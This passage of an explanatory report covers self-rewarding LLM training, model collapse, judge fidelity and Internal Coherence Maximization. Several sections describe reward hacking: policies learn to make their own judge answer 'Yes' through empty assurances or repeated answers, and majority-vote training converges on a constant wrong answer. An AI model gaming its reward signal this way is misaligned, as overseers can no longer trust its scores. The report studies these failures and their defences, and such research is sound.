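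It is harder to say which component was responsible. The researchers repeated the third round from a model at 18.5%, leaving out one component each time. The model reached 22.7% without the agreement loss and 22.4% without the filter on DPO pairs, an improvement of about four points in each case. Pairs on which both judges agreed had more accurate labels on RewardBench, but the judges are part of the same network, so the filter doesn't remove biases they share. Mistral-7B's answers doubled in length during training, despite a correction for length in the last round.

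### Self-judgement in released models

Moonshot AI used self-judgement to train Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025. Results on many maths and coding tasks can be checked with programs or against known answers, but creative writing can't. For such tasks, according to the Kimi announcement, the model acts as its own critic and scores its work against rubrics. Moonshot first taught the model to judge with a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt and compares them in pairs to rank them.

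People wrote some of the rubrics to suit particular kinds of instruction. Others apply generally. A guide to the model by the cloud company DigitalOcean lists clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity among these. Another group forbids opening with praise or defending the answer's quality, since either could impress the judge without improving the answer. Answers over a fixed length also receive a penalty.

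Moonshot continually updates the critic using the policy's answers to tasks with known correct results, which gives the critic a training signal that doesn't depend on its own judgment. If the critic prefers a wrong proof or a program that fails its tests, training can correct it. Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to tasks without a checkable answer.

There is reason to doubt how far it transfers. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) compares policies trained only on checkable tasks with policies trained against a reward model on open-ended prompts. With Qwen3-8B, both kinds improved on maths and code, but the policies trained only on checkable tasks stayed far behind on open-ended questions. A re-test of three policies with a second judge confirmed the gap. The experiment tested how well policies write, not how well they judge, so it does not refute Moonshot's claim, but it does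 suggest that the preference data and rubrics account for much of the improvement on open-ended tasks.

DeepSeek went further in merging the two roles. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company released DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. On tasks that are hard to check, the policy also serves as the reward model, and reinforcement learning trains its writing and its judging together. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that this reduces the need for large-scale human annotation but still requires evaluation data built around rubrics. Kili has a commercial interest in saying that such data is still needed, though the claim fits what Moonshot did.

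Other developers train a dedicated judge. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a generative reward model for tasks that programs cannot check. The model learns from curated preference pairs and compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer, which keeps the scores comparable as the policy improves. The developers of Thomson also use judge models, but they calibrate them against the preferences of subject-matter experts and use automatic checks wherever a task has a definite outcome.

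## What happens when a model keeps training on its own scores

Most of the self-rewarding experiments described so far lasted two to four rounds. When training runs longer or starts with a weaker judge, quality often rises and then falls, sometimes far below its starting level. Researchers call a severe fall a collapse.

### How the loop goes wrong

Every judge overrates some answers. Suppose a judge gives an extra point to any answer containing a statement that it is correct, and 5% of the policy's answers contain one. Training rewards the highest-scoring of several answers, so much more than 5% of the rewarded answers will contain such a statement, and the next policy will produce it more often. A model that judges its own answers also tends to miss its own mistakes. Self-training has the same problem, known as confirmation bias, but here the model also writes the examples it labels.

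The answers also become less varied. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a maths problem 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and various other answers the remaining 20%. Suppose also that the most common answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0. Under the penalised objective used in RLHF, with $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies the most common answer's probability by $e$ (about 2.7) and rescales. The wrong answer rises to 73% and the right one falls to 16%. A second round, starting from the new policy, takes them to 88% and 7%. Soon almost every sample contains the same mistake, leaving almost no better answers to compare it with.

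The same arithmetic would have favoured the right answer if it had been the most common one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewards based on a model's own confidence or consistency all sharpen its initial preferences in this way. In the paper's experiments, performance rose and then fell with every such reward, and the timing depended more on what the model knew before training than on the training settings.

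### Self-reward fidelity

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measure how reliable a model's scores are while it trains. Self-reward fidelity is the average agreement between the model's score and a trusted reference score on answers that the current policy writes:

$$\mathrm{SRF} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\,\big]$$

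Here $r$ is the model's own score and $o$ is the reference score, both between 0 and 1. If the scores are verdicts, such as "safe" or "unsafe", fidelity is the share of answers on which the verdicts match. Fidelity has to be measured again as the policy changes, because a judge that was reliable on the policy's earlier answers may not be reliable on its new ones.

The researchers ran ordinary self-rewarding and CREAM on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, each model wrote five answers per question and judged them. The questions came from datasets on safety, general knowledge and reasoning. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores.

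On the safety questions, the share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 86.6% to 90.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. For Llama-3.2-3B it fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, although nobody had tampered with the model's training. Llama-3.2-3B had started with almost as many good answers as Llama-3.1-8B, but its fidelity was only 71.8%, compared with 84.8% for the larger model. With CREAM, Llama-3.2-3B fell to 56.4% instead.

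Zhu and colleagues also ran two stress tests that changed only the training questions. One concentrated training on questions where the model judged badly, and the other altered the questions in a way that raised the model's scores without improving its answers. In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B ended at 74.5% instead of 92.2%. Llama-3.2-3B ended lower, at 39.9% and 32.1% in the two tests, but these results are less informative because it had collapsed to 45.4% without either change.

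### Where improvement turns into decline

To find out how much fidelity matters, Zhu and colleagues kept the model and training method fixed and flipped a chosen share of the labels that agreed with the reference. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B on the safety questions, starting from 89.9% good answers:

| Correct labels flipped | Fidelity at the start | Good answers after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
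| None | 84.8% | 92.2% |
| 5% | 80.6% | 90.2% |
| 10% | about 76% | 83.8% |
| 15% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 80% | 17.0% | 11.6% |

Training therefore stopped helping at a fidelity of about 80% and did serious harm by 72%. Correcting some of the model's wrong labels raised the final result to as much as 95.6%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the transition lay at a fidelity of between about 75% and 77%, and answers improved consistently only when the researchers corrected enough labels to bring fidelity to about 80%. Zhu and colleagues stress that the range depends on the model and the task, so 80% is not a general safety limit.

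A judge can have high fidelity even when its scores are useless for training. If 90% of the answers are good, a judge that approves everything has a fidelity of 90%, higher than the 84.8% of the real judge in Llama-3.1-8B, but its scores don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. The collapsed models may have ended up with such a judge. Its fidelity would equal the share of good answers, and the two figures were almost the same for Llama-3.2-3B after training (44.4% and 45.4%). A developer should therefore also check how often the judge rejects bad answers.

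### Keeping the judge from drifting

In self-rewarding training, bad labels teach the policy to write worse answers. They can also make the judge worse, which leads to more bad labels. Zhu and colleagues separated the two effects by repeating some runs with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The first update was the same in both versions. At a starting fidelity of 72.1%, the share of good answers then fell by another 12.8 points when the judge kept changing, but by only 0.1 points when it was frozen, so almost all of this further drop came from the judge getting worse.

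The judge changes because it shares its parameters with the policy. If $g_A$ is the gradient from training on answers, $g_J$ is the gradient that would make the judge more accurate, and $\eta$ is the step size, one small update changes the judge's loss $L_J$ to approximately

$$L_J - \eta\, g_J \cdot g_A$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their inner product is positive, and learning to answer better also improves the judge. Bad labels can turn $g_A$ so far that the inner product becomes negative, and the update then makes the judge worse. The proof covers only a single step and does not show that a collapse must follow.

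The researchers' proposed defence removes part of each update that would change the judge's verdicts. Before training, the model writes answers to 16 sample questions. At the start of each round, the program finds the directions in parameter space that would change the model's verdicts on these answers. It then replaces each update $g$ with

$$\hat g = g - \alpha\, QQ^{\top} g$$

where $QQ^{\top}g$ is the part of the update that lies in those directions and $\alpha$ is normally 0.5. To a first approximation, this halves the change in the 16 verdicts and leaves the rest of the update alone. It needs no trusted labels and added about 2.4% to the training time.

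With the defence, Llama-3.2-3B ended ordinary training at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, still below its starting point. The stronger models lost at most 0.3 points. In the first stress test, Llama-3.1-8B ended at 85.2% with the defence and 87.7% with a frozen judge, but Qwen-2.5-7B did better with the defence (81.7% against 79.4%). These are single runs, so they don't show which method is better in general.

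The defence slows good changes to the judge as well as bad ones. Of the changes it removed during ordinary training of Llama-3.1-8B, about 45% would have improved the judge and 40% would have harmed it. Under the stress test, 76% of what it removed was harmful. Protecting the verdicts on safety questions also helped much less when the model trained on general knowledge or reasoning.

### A reward that rises while accuracy falls

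Three rounds are few compared with reinforcement learning, which can update a policy hundreds of times. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the school maths problems in GSM8K by asking the model the same general question, "Is the answer correct?", about each of its solutions. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes", so a probability of 0.5 gives a reward of −0.69 and 0.9 gives −0.11.

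At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching that of a policy trained with the true answers. But when the researchers continued training far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned what makes the judge output "Yes". Its solutions became formulaic, with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over.

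The early gain may be due more to the base model than to the method. In a separate study of a slowly changing teacher, described below, the same model scored 26% on GSM8K before training but 71% on a harder set of maths problems. The low score is therefore probably due partly to trouble with answer format or with stopping, which a model can correct without learning new mathematics.

### Rewarding agreement and confidence

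Two other self-generated rewards do not ask the model for a judgement at all. Majority voting samples several solutions to a problem and gives a reward of 1 to those whose final answer is the most common one, and 0 to the rest. Self-certainty rewards a solution for the confidence with which the model chose each word:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

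Here $U$ gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability, and the formula measures how far the model's prediction at each position is from $U$, regardless of whether the solution is right. With a vocabulary of only two words, a 50–50 prediction scores 0, a 90–10 prediction scores 0.51 and a 99–1 prediction scores 1.61.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested both rewards, majority voting and self-certainty, on problems with known answers, using 1,024 training problems. Majority voting led to lasting improvement, in both maths and science, only for a Qwen model with extra pretraining on maths. Another Qwen model improved in science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. Training on self-certainty collapsed in every setting, and on maths it did so after only about 200 steps even for the model with extra pretraining.

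*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) gives an example of how majority voting fails. A problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a fraction. The model correctly finds the fraction, 109/33, and the sum, 142, but then gives 0 as its final answer. If every sample does the same, 0 becomes the majority answer and every sample receives full reward. Samples agree most easily on an answer that doesn't depend on the question. During this run, the accuracy of the majority answers rose briefly and then fell to almost zero.

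The reasoning in this example is right and only the last step is wrong, so the problem may lie in how training treats the final answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) attributes the collapse to excessive optimisation of the answer tokens and leaves them out of the gradient, so the policy learns only from the reasoning before them. The results were comparable to those from training with true answers.

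A wrong majority on one problem need not be disastrous, but errors on many problems can cause collapse if they push the policy in the same direction, as they do when 0 becomes the answer to everything. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority votes can replace verified answers when their errors have no shared component, because such errors can largely cancel across a batch. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) tested the shared direction more directly and found that removing it prevented collapse entirely, while restoring it brought the collapse back. Collapse also became worse as the training set grew. An earlier experiment cited there was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. More unlabelled data, normally an advantage, can therefore make this kind of training less stable.

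Wrong labels also seem to do less harm when they stay fixed. Rahman and colleagues replaced the true answers to 70% of the problems with the model's own most common wrong answers and kept these labels unchanged throughout training. Qwen models still improved in maths and science. This finding agrees with the frozen-judge result, although the comparison with majority voting is loose because the other 30% of the labels were guaranteed to be right.

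### Collapse with a correct reward

Performance can collapse even without a bad judge. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to write programs and rewarded it only when the code passed its tests. The pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200, although the task never changed. This was a single run, but shorter runs with several random seeds also peaked and declined.

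Here the reward fell along with the quality of the programs, so the policy was not exploiting the grader. Lin suggests that training narrowed the policy around a few patterns that had earned rewards and overwrote more general programming ability. This kind of collapse is easy to see on the reward curve, which looks excellent throughout when a policy exploits its own judge.

Lin's result also means that better scores alone do not guarantee stable training. The experiments used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO gave better final results with the 7-billion-parameter model, but individual runs still fell about as far from their peak by the end of training as they did with REINFORCE.

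### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before performance drops. Rentschler and Roberts note that this works if the developer tracks accuracy on a validation set, though the policy would still learn to exploit the judge if training resumed. The validation problems need known answers, so a method that trains without labels still needs some to decide when to stop. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the majority answers become steadily less accurate before performance drops sharply, so checking a sample of them could give an early warning.

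Stopping early made a large difference in one of Lin's tests. Training for 20 more steps from the checkpoint at the peak gave a pass rate of 81%, while the same training from a collapsed checkpoint gave 0%. Over ten consecutive short runs, a rule that adjusted the length of each run and continued from the best checkpoint gave a final pass rate of 22.2%, compared with 11.8% without the rule. These averages cover only five and three seeds, and their error ranges overlap. The untrained model had scored about 25%, so the rule mainly reduced the decline caused by training.

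A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help. After three consecutive runs, the policy without a penalty had a pass rate of 22%, and the two with penalties had 8% and 0%. Lin attributes this to each run using the previous run's damaged policy as its reference, so the penalty kept the new policy close to the damaged one.

### Using a frozen, separate or slower judge

A frozen judge cannot deteriorate, but the policy can still learn to exploit its weaknesses. When Rentschler and Roberts used frozen copies of two other small models, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, as judges, accuracy peaked and then declined. They also averaged the scores of four judges, three of them frozen models from different developers. This smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found empty arguments that most of the judges accepted.

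Freezing the judge also stops it from improving. Zhang and colleagues tried a compromise in which majority votes come from a teacher that slowly follows the policy, so the policy can't quickly change the answers that determine its own reward. Each training step moves the teacher about 1% of the way towards the policy at first, and 0.01% or less by the end. In another version, the majority answer to a rephrased question serves as the label for the original, and vice versa.

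The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 maths problems. MATH500 and AMC contain harder problems than GSM8K.

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.2% | 71.2% | 21.1% |
| Majority of the policy's answers | 64.1% | 73.4% | 40.8% |
| Majority on a rephrased question | 75.9% | 73.8% | 43.8% |
| Majority of a slow teacher's answers | 91.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% |
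| True answers | 85.1% | 83.6% | 52.9% |

Training with the slow teacher beat ordinary majority voting on all three tests. It also beat training on the true answers on the easiest test, but true answers remained clearly better on the harder problems. Rephrasing was less dependable, since it kept training stable on another dataset but did not prevent collapse on this one. A completely frozen teacher did worse than the slow one in most tests because its labels never improved.

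Rahman and colleagues instead prepared the policy before reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B gained little or nothing from majority voting until they fine-tuned it on written reasoning for 43,500 maths problems. It gained more when they also pretrained it on additional mathematical text before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. This preparation does not itself reduce the need for labels, because the researchers kept only reasoning that led to correct answers.

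### Adding a few trusted labels

The most promising result for saving human work comes from Rentschler and Roberts. They added the true answer to the judge's prompt for a random share of the problems before asking whether the policy's answer was correct. With true answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable over the same long training run that had previously collapsed. With 1%, which is 75 known answers for a dataset of 7,500 problems, accuracy declined only slightly.

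Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithmic reward may also help. If empty assurances raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, the policy gains about 0.1. If the judge recognises a wrong answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.0001, the reward is −9.2. One failed check can therefore outweigh nearly a hundred small gains, at least when other answers to the same problem are right. Standard GRPO would weaken this effect by rescaling rewards within each group, but Rentschler and Roberts left out the rescaling. Other training methods might need more than 1% known answers.

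A developer can also choose which problems to check. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, ignoring the problems with wrong majority answers was enough to stabilise training. Finding those problems requires the true answers, so the paper's method requests them only for selected problems. Like other forms of active selection, this method may miss mistakes that the model makes confidently and consistently.

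### From checkable answers to open-ended preferences

Most of this evidence comes from maths, science and programming, where researchers can measure exactly when quality starts to fall. The safety experiments are closer to ordinary preference training, but they still reduce each answer to a yes-or-no verdict and use GPT-5 as the reference. He and colleagues explicitly exclude general self-rewarding methods from their analysis. The policies trained in the main experiments above had at most 8 billion parameters, and much larger models may judge their own answers accurately enough for training to keep helping.

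Majority voting does not apply directly to open-ended prompts, because two good essays rarely share a final answer. The feedback between policy and judge should still occur, since it arises whenever a model trains on its own scores and uses the same parameters for both roles. Meta-Rewarding showed signs of it on open-ended prompts, where the judge's scores rose even for answers that had not changed. A decline in answer quality is also harder to notice on these prompts, because there is no validation accuracy to measure and another judge model may have the same preference for long or confident answers.

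A 1% share of trusted labels is unlikely to be enough for open-ended preferences. Maths problems can be checked against a known answer, but a crowdworker's choice between two replies may be right only about 75% of the time. At that rate, labelling errors halve the measured difference between good and bad answers, so detecting it takes at least four times as many labels.

Developers can still use human labels to monitor training. Zhu and colleagues could usually distinguish a healthy run, with a fidelity of 91%, from a damaged one at 74% by checking 32 answers. Smaller differences need larger samples. Around 300 answers would give a standard error of two percentage points when fidelity is near 85%, and would cost $300 per check at $1 per label. But the 80% level found with GPT-5 as the reference can't serve as a limit for human labels. If annotators are right 75% of the time, even a perfect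 judge would agree with them on only 75% of answers. A fall in agreement from one round to the next is therefore a better warning than the level itself.

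## Training a reward model with no human labels: Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). The method labels a whole dataset together, searching for the labels that fit one another best. In self-rewarding training, the labels change whenever the policy does, but ICM produces a fixed set before training starts. These labels can therefore replace the human comparisons used to train an ordinary reward model.

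Internal Coherence Maximization uses a pretrained model with no chat training. Wen and colleagues assume that the model has already learned from ordinary text what people mean by "correct" or "helpful", and that the labels only have to bring out this knowledge.

### Scoring a set of labels

Every item is a claim to mark True or False. A preference pair becomes two claims, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". For a dataset $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

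$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) \;-\; I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each claim, the program prompts the model with all the other labelled claims and records the probability the model gives to this claim's label. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as True. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50, and the researchers sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30.

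Suppose that one prompt asks for the capital of Australia. Answer A is the single word "Canberra", and answer B is a long paragraph in favour of Sydney. Another prompt asks how many legs a spider has. Answer C is "eight", and answer D is a long paragraph that arrives at six. The table scores four ways to label the claims "A beats B", "B beats A", "C beats D" and "D beats C", with invented probabilities and $\alpha = 20$:

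| Labels | Pattern | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | Correct answers win | 0.90 | 0 | −8.4 |
| True, False, False, True | None | 0.50 | 0 | −55.5 |
| False, True, False, True | Long answers win | 0.80 | 0 | −17.9 |
| True, True, True, True | Everything is true | 0.93 | 4 | −9.8 |

The formula counts each contradictory pair twice. The first set scores highest. The third set is equally free of contradictions and follows an equally clear pattern, and scores lower only because this model is more likely to interpret "better" as "correct" than as "long".

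With $\alpha = 50$, the last set would have the highest score, at −18.5 compared with −21.1 for the first. The penalty for contradictions is therefore weak, and Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions. Their search also repairs them directly.

### The search

Trying every possible set of labels is feasible for four claims, which allow only 16, but not for 2,000. ICM therefore borrows from simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck.

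The program starts with about eight claims and gives them random labels. At each step it draws another claim, usually one with a logical link to a claim it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others. If this creates a contradiction, the program tries the consistent ways to label the two claims and picks the one with the highest score. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability

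$$e^{\Delta/T}, \qquad T = \max\left\{0.01,\; \frac{10}{1+0.99\log n}\right\}$$

where $n$ is the number of the step. A drop of 5 points survives 61% of the time at the first step and 2% of the time at the thousandth. The program can also draw a claim again and change its label, so early mistakes need not last. When the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, the final accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

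The search is slow because each new label changes the prompt for every label already in the set. Labelling 256 claims takes at least about 33,000 model evaluations, and doubling the number of claims quadruples the number of evaluations. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) reports that labelling 256 claims with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four H200s, which are powerful data-centre GPUs.

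### Results with Llama models

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with about 2,000 to 2,600 training claims in each of the first three. In GSM8K verification, the model decides whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. TruthfulQA contains true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Alpaca asks which of two answers is more helpful and harmless. In the last task, the model guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models that learned from each kind of label:

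| Task | Model size | Reference labels | Crowdsourced labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 8B | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 70B | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 70B | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 70B | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM came within about a point of the reference labels on all three tasks that have them. On Alpaca it beat crowdsourced labels by 2.5 points, but those labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were the majority verdict of four. The lead is also modest, since the standard error on a test of 933 claims is about 1.5 points.

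GPT-4o's labels did worse than ICM's on every task, although GPT-4o is a chat model trained on human feedback. On Alpaca, GPT-4o's labels did about as well as crowdsourced ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train chat models may limit how well those models judge helpfulness.

They chose the last task because models do better than people at it. Five annotators, all experienced readers and writers, were right only 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, so human labels would have been a poor training signal regardless of cost.

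### A reward model for a Claude-based assistant

Anthropic tried ICM on its own production data twice. In the June 2025 version of the study, Claude 3 Haiku used ICM to label 6,000 of nearly 400,000 examples. A reward model trained on these labels then labelled the rest, and a final reward model was trained on the full set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for one trained on the human labels.

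The researchers then trained the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku against each reward model for 20,000 episodes. The policy trained with the ICM reward model won 60% of its comparisons with the policy trained on human labels. The judge was the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both policies were much weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of its comparisons with the policy trained on human labels.

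A later version of the study replaces this experiment with one on Claude 4 Sonnet, a much stronger model. Production examples can run to thousands of tokens, too long for hundreds of them to fit into one prompt, so the researchers changed the search. The pretrained model first labels every pair. The program then splits the data into several parts, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all parts but one, and has that copy relabel the part it did not see. When claims are logically linked, the most confident label determines the others. The cycle then repeats with a new split. This is close to the self-training in SSRM, except that it starts with no labelled pairs and no model relabels a pair it has just trained on.

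Reward models trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM averaged 69% on RewardBench for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79% for Claude 4 Sonnet, beating those trained on 512 human labels by 15.2% and 6% respectively. Compared with human labels on all 5,000 pairs, ICM labels produced a slightly better reward model for Claude 3.5 Haiku but a worse one for Claude 4 Sonnet.

The human labels helped most on two hard test sets, one of chat answers and one of maths. Most of the reward models were close to chance on both, while Claude 4 Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The human labels apparently contained information that the search could not get from the model.

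On average, the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant trained with ICM's reward model matched its counterpart trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. This pattern suits developers, who can often do without human comparisons for maths and code. But the average result is less favourable to ICM than the 60% win rate in the first experiment, and it comes from a more recent test of a stronger model. Wen and colleagues expect unsupervised methods to outperform human labels again once models know more than people about the task.

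### Where the information comes from

No person labels anything for ICM, so any information in the labels must already be in the pretrained model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by defining the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the pretrained model. This equals the sum of each answer's log probability given the earlier answers. ICM's score is similar, but it conditions each label on all the others.

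In their example about sauces, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But the probability of mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries together is only 17.5%, whereas the probability of mayonnaise on both is 30%, because people who like mayonnaise put it on everything. The best joint guess is therefore mayonnaise for both.

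Qiu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on accuracy, which rises with the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the true labels. The theorem assumes some labelled examples, and the case with none rests on a conjecture. The bound is also loose: if the model gave each of 1,000 true labels a probability of 0.9 in turn, and the developer had 1,000 labelled examples, it would guarantee an accuracy of only about 21%. The theory explains why a good pretrained model matters, but a developer can't use it to judge whether a particular model is good enough.

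### How much the search itself contributes

In early 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues tested simple methods built from ICM's components on the same datasets. Prompts with randomly labelled examples closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, but the examples show the model what kind of task it faces. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within a point of prompts with correctly labelled examples.

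In one simple method, the model labels a batch of claims, those labels become the examples for the next batch, and a program removes contradictions after each round. This method closed 83% to 100% of the remaining gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning, using a small fraction of the compute ICM needs.

This seems to conflict with another test, in which Wen and colleagues found that models learned much less from labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same when they used ICM to predict the opinions of particular countries and political groups. Equally accurate but less coherent labels lowered scores by about eight points on two opinion surveys. Shi Feng is an author of both studies, so the second is not fully independent. The findings are compatible because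 the simple method also takes every label from one model's interpretation of the task, so its labels should tend to fit together too. Coherent labels do seem to matter, but the evidence for ICM's compute-intensive search is much weaker.

Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce ICM with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to 46% before the program had finished 256 claims. On author gender, accuracy peaked near 65% and fell to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that they had used the same settings. Other researchers had encountered similar problems. Stopping at the peak would require some known labels, as in self-rewarding training.

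Wen and colleagues at first found their results "too good to be true". They deleted the true labels from a copy of the data and ran the method again, and one of them replicated the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code. These checks make accidental training on the true labels unlikely, but they don't explain the collapse.

On TruthfulQA, ICM did use the reference labels, through its consistency rule. This rule requires all answers to a question that share a reference label to receive the same predicted label, so applying it requires knowing the reference labels. For example, the answers to a question about the biggest European city that does not host a national government include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Once the model labels London false, it must label the other three false too. ICM's 90.9% on this task is therefore not a fully unsupervised result.

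Dataset size also matters. With around 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on reference labels gained about 10 points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size. They explain the difference by arguing that a large labelled set teaches a model new things, which methods that draw out existing knowledge cannot do. The Claude 4 Sonnet results fit that explanation.

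### Moral judgements

Moral questions are a natural use for ICM because labels are costly and annotators often disagree. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested it on Norm Bank, a large collection of crowdworkers' verdicts on everyday claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." On a sample of 2,024 claims, ICM's labels matched the crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time with each of four open models.

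They then built a reward model the same way as in Anthropic's first experiment. ICM labelled 4,000 examples, and a Mistral model trained on those examples labelled the rest of the set of about 199,000. They trained the final reward model on the whole set. Its accuracy on new claims was 71.3% to 75.4%, close to that of a reward model trained on the human labels. After 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the ICM-based reward model won 71.7% of comparisons with the policy trained with the human-supervised one. A win that large is surprising because the human-supervised reward model was, if anything, slightly more accurate. The result is also hard to interpret because the account of the experiment does not name the judge.

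Accuracy varied with the kind of moral reasoning. On commonsense judgements, ICM raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy from 67% to 96%. On a test of utilitarian reasoning, in which the model had to decide which of two events was more pleasant, accuracy rose from 49% to only 60%.

In a third test, the models judged whether 213 groups of people have, or should have, various human rights. ICM made errors on 4.1% of the statements, compared with 9.9% for chat models. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in social bias. But the expected label for each right is the same for every group, and ICM favours labels that follow a simple pattern, so the test suits it. A model may also be describing a country accurately when it says people there don't "have" a right. Error rates were much lower when the statement used "should have".

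### Coherent labels for the wrong concept

ICM finds a pattern that the model can predict easily, but its score doesn't require that pattern to be the one the developer intended. Wen and colleagues designed a case where ICM had to fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because what the model has learned about good poems has nothing to do with the sun.

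A search can also settle on a clear pattern that nobody chose. In the LessWrong discussion of *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a reader who had replicated the method described running it on a set of moral dilemmas and having the model describe its labels. According to the model's description, one group of choices stood for restraint and keeping to principles, and the other for assertiveness and taking risks for a moral end. The labels may have been perfectly coherent, but they sorted the choices by temperament rather than by right and wrong. This is only an illustration, because a model's account of its own labelling may be inaccurate.

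In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke such failures. They used the simple bootstrapping method instead of ICM because it needs much less compute and is about as accurate. They also tested methods that read labels from a model's activations. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions, picked at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Less noticeable changes did less harm. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by under 5 points, and a change of tense by under 2.

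Results were worse on political statements. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. In preference data, labels could similarly match the length of a response, as in the third row of the example with Canberra and the spider.

Unbalanced data also caused problems. The researchers trained on sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe, then tested whether each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. Guessing would be right half the time, and no method that learned from this data was right more than 75% of the time. Preference pairs should mostly avoid this problem because the program can generate each comparison in both directions, so that half of the claims are true.

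They are more exposed to another weakness. Given a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements, the methods labelled the value judgements, which have no agreed answer, about as confidently as the maths. ICM could likewise produce a confident label where people's preferences are split, hiding the disagreement. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples of an easier task, helped with some of these problems but solved none reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage if nobody can check the labels.

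### What people still have to do

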